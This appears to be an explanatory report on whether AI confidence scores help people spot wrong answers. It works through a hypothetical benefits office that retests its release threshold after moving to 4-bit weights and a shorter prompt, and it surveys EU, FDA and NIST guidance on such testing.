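A model can also argue against its own answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged answers to physics, chemistry and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned money for each correct judgment. The published scores imply the following acceptance rates.

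| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Arguments for it | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |

Arguments on both sides protected people best against wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only these arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the full reasoning judged the same share correctly (60%, against 54% for people who saw only the answer). Each group had 25 people, who judged eight problems each, so even that gain could be due to chance.

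More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily help. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 2026) gave 192 people answers to hard medical questions, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw it for the whole answer, each step of the argument or each word. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Marking each step led them to do fewer web searches and open fewer of the links provided, as if the display were a substitute for checking. No display reliably improved accuracy.

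The scores behind that result may have been poor, so it doesn't show that displays are useless. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical confidence scores, which are often high for wrong answers. Even sound scores have limits. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust into line with accuracy but didn't improve their decisions, because people couldn't tell right from wrong among answers with the same score. To do better than accepting every answer above a set score, a reader needs information that the score doesn't already reflect.

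### Who should adjust for the subject

None of these experiments directly tested whether people notice that confidence is less informative in one subject than in another, but the indirect evidence suggests they don't. Without feedback, the students followed an assistant that was always wrong as readily as one that was always right, and a difference between subjects is much harder to spot. Knowledge of the subject may not help much. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who expected to do well on a topic judged the model's answers about it no better than others did.

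People judge answers differently depending on the subject, but not necessarily for the right reason. Participants in the screenshot experiment rated medical answers as less accurate than answers in the other two subjects, regardless of the indicator. The difference between high and low confidence affected their ratings similarly in all three subjects. They seem to have been warier of medicine in general, without giving the confidence score any less weight there.

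MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* describes how people make this worse by generalizing from what a language model does well, as they do with other people. For example, we expect a friend who often corrects other people's grammar to write good sentences too. Similarly, a customer who has had good answers about cars with a stated confidence of 90% will probably expect travel answers with the same stated confidence to be just as good.

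Experience would correct this only slowly. In the earlier example, one threshold was used for both travel and cars. At those error rates, an employee who saw 50 released answers on each subject and learned of every error would still see no more errors in travel than in cars about one time in six.

The company therefore has to recalibrate the scores for each subject separately before anyone sees them. But in subjects where confidence barely separates right from wrong answers, this would give every answer nearly the same score. A "90%" on every travel answer might be accurate, but it wouldn't help an employee decide which ones to check, and it might discourage checking. For those subjects, the company would do better to omit the score and tell employees that it has no useful one.

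To test whether displaying an AI system's confidence scores helps employees catch errors, an employer can show the scores to half of them and compare how many errors each half misses.

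## How a deployed system should account for its inference setup

When an operator changes a model's precision, prompt or any other part of its setup, they can't know whether the old confidence threshold still works until someone tests it again. A hypothetical example shows how to run that test and what it requires.

A county benefits office uses an AI assistant to answer residents' questions about pensions, child benefit, unemployment, housing and disability. It receives 10,000 questions a month, 2,000 on each subject. The assistant rates its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The office releases answers rated 90 or above straight to the resident, and a caseworker checks the rest at $6 each. The office wants fewer than 2% of the released answers to be wrong.

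The office now plans two changes. A 4-bit copy of the model would save $6,000 a month in server rental, and a new prompt would limit answers to three sentences so they fit in a text message.

### Record the setup

The office first records everything that could affect the answers or the ratings. It needs this record to tell later whether a test still describes the running system. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the prompt templates, the sampling settings (such as temperature) and the reasoning effort. It warns that two providers may serve the same model at different precisions, and that answers can vary even at temperature zero.

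The record for a confidence threshold also needs to include details such as the wording of the request for a rating and what the software does when the rating is missing.

| | Old setup | New setup |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 16 bits | 4 bits, with the compression method and its sample text on file |
| Prompt | Version 7, full answers | Version 8, three sentences at most |
| Confidence request | 0–100, after the answer | The same |
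| Temperature and reasoning budget | 0.3, medium | The same |
| Search | Current benefits handbook | The same |
| Missing rating | Software inserts 50 | Software leaves it blank |

### Grade answers from the work itself

The test questions should come from the office's own work, because confidence ratings that are reliable on a public benchmark may not be reliable on benefits questions. The office draws 1,000 recent questions per subject from its files, leaving out any whose rules have since changed. The caseworkers' replies on file serve as the answer key. The office runs all 5,000 questions through the new setup exactly as it would run residents' questions. Caseworkers grade the answers at $2 each, or $10,000 in all. They don't see the confidence ratings, since a "98" beside an answer might make them more lenient.

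Grading mistakes matter more here than in an ordinary accuracy test. If graders wrongly fail one right answer in 100, a system whose released answers are 1% wrong will appear 2% wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports this problem in a customer-service benchmark, where faulty answer keys made confident, correct AI agents look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, scores for predicting failure improved for almost every agent. The office therefore has a second caseworker regrade every confident answer that the first one failed, and a random sample of those the first one passed.

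The office uses 300 questions per subject to choose a threshold and keeps the other 700 to test it, because a threshold chosen for doing well on one set of answers will usually do worse on new ones. As a rule of thumb, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning instead. The office needs the larger share for testing because it takes far more answers to demonstrate a low error rate than to choose a threshold.

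Of the 1,500 answers used to choose a threshold, 45 have no rating. The office leaves them out when it measures how well the ratings work, but counts them in the workload, because a caseworker has to check every answer without a rating.

### Choose a threshold

Next, the office checks whether confidence still varies with correctness at the threshold it plans to use. Of the 1,455 rated answers, 1,395 are right and 60 are wrong. The model gave a confidence of 90 or more to 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. That difference is enough to pass Cacioli's validity screen, so the ratings are worth using, but the old threshold no longer screens out wrong answers reliably.

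| Setup and threshold | Released, of 1,500 | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|
| Old setup, 90 | 750 | 7 (0.9%) |
| New setup, 90 | 1,367 | 42 (3.1%) |
| New setup, 95 | 1,190 | 26 (2.2%) |
| New setup, 97 | 992 | 15 (1.5%) |

If the office had kept the threshold at 90, about 280 wrong answers a month would have reached residents instead of 47. The caseworkers' queue would also have shrunk by more than 80%, which a manager could easily have mistaken for an improvement.

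Because the office changed two things at once, it can't tell from this table which one raised the error rate. It can find out by running the same questions through the two mixed setups. Suppose the error rate at a threshold of 90 is 1.1% for the 4-bit copy with the old prompt, and 2.7% for the 16-bit model with the new one. The prompt is then the main cause, and restoring the old one would be the simplest fix. But the office wants to keep the short answers, so it raises the threshold to 97 instead.

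A separate threshold for each subject might be even better, but the four easier subjects have only about nine wrong answers each among these 300 questions, too few to set a threshold.

### Test each subject

If exactly 2% of released answers were wrong, a sample of 149 would have a 4.9% chance (0.98^149) of containing no errors. Finding no errors in 149 answers therefore supports an error rate below 2% at 95% confidence. Sixteen labels may be enough to fit a recalibration formula, but finding no errors in 16 answers supports only a rate below about 17% at the same confidence level.

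A test that finds some errors can still support the limit if it covers more answers.

| Errors found | Released answers needed to support a rate below 2% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 149 |
| 1 | 236 |
| 2 | 313 |
| 3 | 386 |
| 4 | 456 |

The office applies this rule to the 700 questions per subject that it has not yet used.

| Subject | Released at 97 | Wrong among them | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child benefit | 505 | 2 | Release at 97 |
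| Pensions | 520 | 3 | Release at 97 |
| Unemployment | 490 | 4 | Release at 97 |
| Housing | 460 | 7 (1.5%) | Review everything for now |
| Disability | 340 | 24 (7.1%) | Review everything |

Housing fails even though its measured error rate is below 2%, because seven errors in 460 answers are compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%. This may just be bad luck. Caseworkers will now read every housing answer anyway, and if they note whether each one was right, the office will have 2,000 more graded answers in a month with little extra work.

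The problem is different for disability, where the rules have many exceptions that the three-sentence answers often leave out. Without any threshold, 8.4% of the rated disability answers would be wrong. A threshold of 97 barely helps, because it releases 51% of the right answers and 43% of the wrong ones. Raising it further would mostly withhold more right answers, so all disability questions go to a caseworker until the office changes the prompt or finds a better signal.

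Caseworkers will check about 5,670 answers a month for $34,000, compared with $30,000 under the old setup. The cheaper servers save $6,000, for a net saving of $2,000 a month. The $10,000 test will therefore pay for itself in five months, or in about one if housing passes its next test.

### Audit the released answers

After the launch, the office has to check a random sample of the answers that went straight to residents. Caseworkers' corrections can't replace this check, even though they take no extra work, because caseworkers see only the answers the threshold withheld. In the test, 63 of the rated answers in the three approved subjects were wrong, and nine of those were rated 97 or above. An audit of withheld answers would have missed those nine. Complaints can't replace the check either, because a resident who is wrongly told that they don't qualify may believe it.

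A monthly audit of 149 answers costs about $900, but a rule that allows no errors would raise many false alarms. The test suggests a true error rate of about 0.6% in the approved subjects, and at that rate an audit of 149 answers would find no errors only 41% of the time. An audit of 456 answers that allows up to four errors would pass 86% of the time. The office can therefore audit 152 answers a month and apply the four-error limit to each quarter's total, while investigating each error as soon as it is found. It may combine the months only if the setup stays the same.

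Such an audit measures the error rate for the three subjects combined. Each subject contributes about 50 answers a month, and 50 answers without an error show only that its error rate is below 6%. To show a rate below 2% in each of five subjects, an office would need at least 5 × 149 = 745 released answers without an error, but each subject would still have its own 5% risk of passing wrongly. Keeping the risk that any of the five passes wrongly at 5% takes 228 answers per subject, or 1,140 in all.

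### When to test again

Some changes call for the full test, but others need only a quick look.

| What happened | What the office does |
|---|---|
| New model version, precision, temperature, reasoning budget, search tool or rating scale, or a substantial change to the prompt | Runs the full test before launch |
| Small prompt edit or software update | Runs a quick comparison on 300 questions |
| Benefit rules changed | Corrects the answer key and tests the affected subjects |
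| New subject | Reviews everything until it has enough graded answers |
| Audit found too many errors | Reviews everything in the affected subjects and looks for the cause |
| Sudden jump in released answers or missing ratings | Looks for an unannounced change and runs the quick comparison |

For the quick comparison, the office runs 300 old questions through both versions and counts how often an answer went from right to wrong, went from wrong to right, or crossed the threshold. Caseworkers have to grade only the answers whose meaning changed, so the comparison takes little of their time. If nothing changed in the 300, the edit probably affects fewer than 1% of questions. At a temperature of 0.3, though, some answers will change by chance, so the office should also run the old version twice. If six results differ between the two old runs and seven between old and new, the edit had no visible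 effect, but if 25 differ between old and new, the office needs the full test.

Monitoring the share of released answers takes almost no effort and would have revealed the jump from 50% to 91% in this example. A steady share doesn't rule out a problem, since a model can become less accurate without becoming less confident. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that quantization, software bugs or a provider's changes may degrade a model, and that the degradation may hardly show in overall results.

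### Three policies and their costs

Instead of measuring every new setup, the office could test all the setups it is likely to use and always apply the highest threshold that any of them needs, much as max-threshold calibration does for prediction sets. In the table, that threshold is assumed to be 99 and to release 45% of the answers in the three approved subjects, with 0.3% of the released answers wrong. The office could also stop using confidence to release answers and rely on other checks.

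| Policy | Released unchecked each month | Errors among them | Monthly cost of review | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure each setup | 4,330 | 26 | $34,000 | $10,000 per change |
| Highest threshold for four setups | 2,700 | 8 | $43,800 | $40,000 once |
| Caseworkers read everything | 0 | 0 | $60,000 | None |

The highest threshold costs the office $9,800 more in review each month, about the price of one test. Measuring each setup is therefore cheaper unless the setup changes about monthly or more often. Measuring suits an operator that controls its own system, changes it rarely and can get answers graded.

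Using the highest threshold makes more sense when a provider switches between several known versions without saying which one produced an answer. It doesn't protect against a version the office never tested, and its guarantee is weaker for release thresholds than for prediction sets. Raising a release threshold can't increase the number of wrong answers that go out, but it can increase their share of released answers if it withholds a larger fraction of the right answers than of the wrong ones. The office still has to check every setup for this.

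Dropping confidence altogether is the right choice where it can't separate errors from correct answers, as with disability questions, or where even a rare error would do too much harm. The first problem may be common among AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and report that most agents could not distinguish the tasks they would complete correctly from those they would fail.

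The replacement could be ordinary software instead of a caseworker, because much of benefits law consists of fixed rules. A program could recalculate a payment or check whether an answer mentions the exceptions that apply. If it caught 80% of the wrong disability answers and flagged no right ones, about 1.8% of the unflagged answers would be wrong. That rate would be within the office's limit, and the program would cost far less than reading every answer. But the office would also have to use graded answers to measure what share of errors the program catches. A second language model used as the checker might well make the same mistakes as the first.

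### What official texts require

The most relevant European rule is *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, which requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The article doesn't mention the model's own confidence or require separate figures by subject or inference setup, so a provider could declare one overall accuracy figure that hides lower accuracy on a subject like disability. The requirement of consistent performance arguably implies that a system should be retested after a move to 4-bit precision, but the article doesn't state this.

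These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or credit assessment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement also covers Articles 13 and 14, on information for deployers and human oversight. An assistant that helps decide who gets a benefit would probably count as high-risk, but one that only explains benefit rules may not.

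The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) advice on medical devices comes closest to the office's procedure. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can get planned changes to an AI device approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a three-part plan that describes the changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The manufacturer also sets the criteria for success beforehand, keeps the test data away from the developers, and promises not to make a change that fails. The FDA reissued this guidance, which is not binding, in August 2025 and kept the three-part plan.

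The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with the previous one, which would also help the benefits office. Ten updates that each lower accuracy by half a percentage point could all pass a comparison with the previous version, although together they would lower it by five points. The FDA also asks how manufacturers will choose sample sizes, handle missing data and test high-risk subgroups of patients. Its questions on performance testing do not cover whether the device's confidence identifies its errors.

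The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes voluntary guidance on testing language models. In January 2026, its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft for organizations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI. Researchers at Princeton University pointed out that the draft doesn't cover asking a system for its confidence and comparing that with the results. They proposed adding this, along with repeated runs of each task and tests with reworded prompts.

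A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides a form for describing a model. The form has no field for the prompt, the temperature or the model's confidence, and error margins, a change log and results broken down by group are all optional. It covers only the model's architecture and weights, because NIST considers practices for documenting whole systems less mature and has left them to later work.

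The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the setup and to test under realistic conditions, but its guidance covers what models can do, not whether their confidence is reliable. None of these texts calls for confidence results by subject or by setup. A benefits office that buys its assistant from a supplier would have to require those results in the contract, along with notice before any change to the setup.
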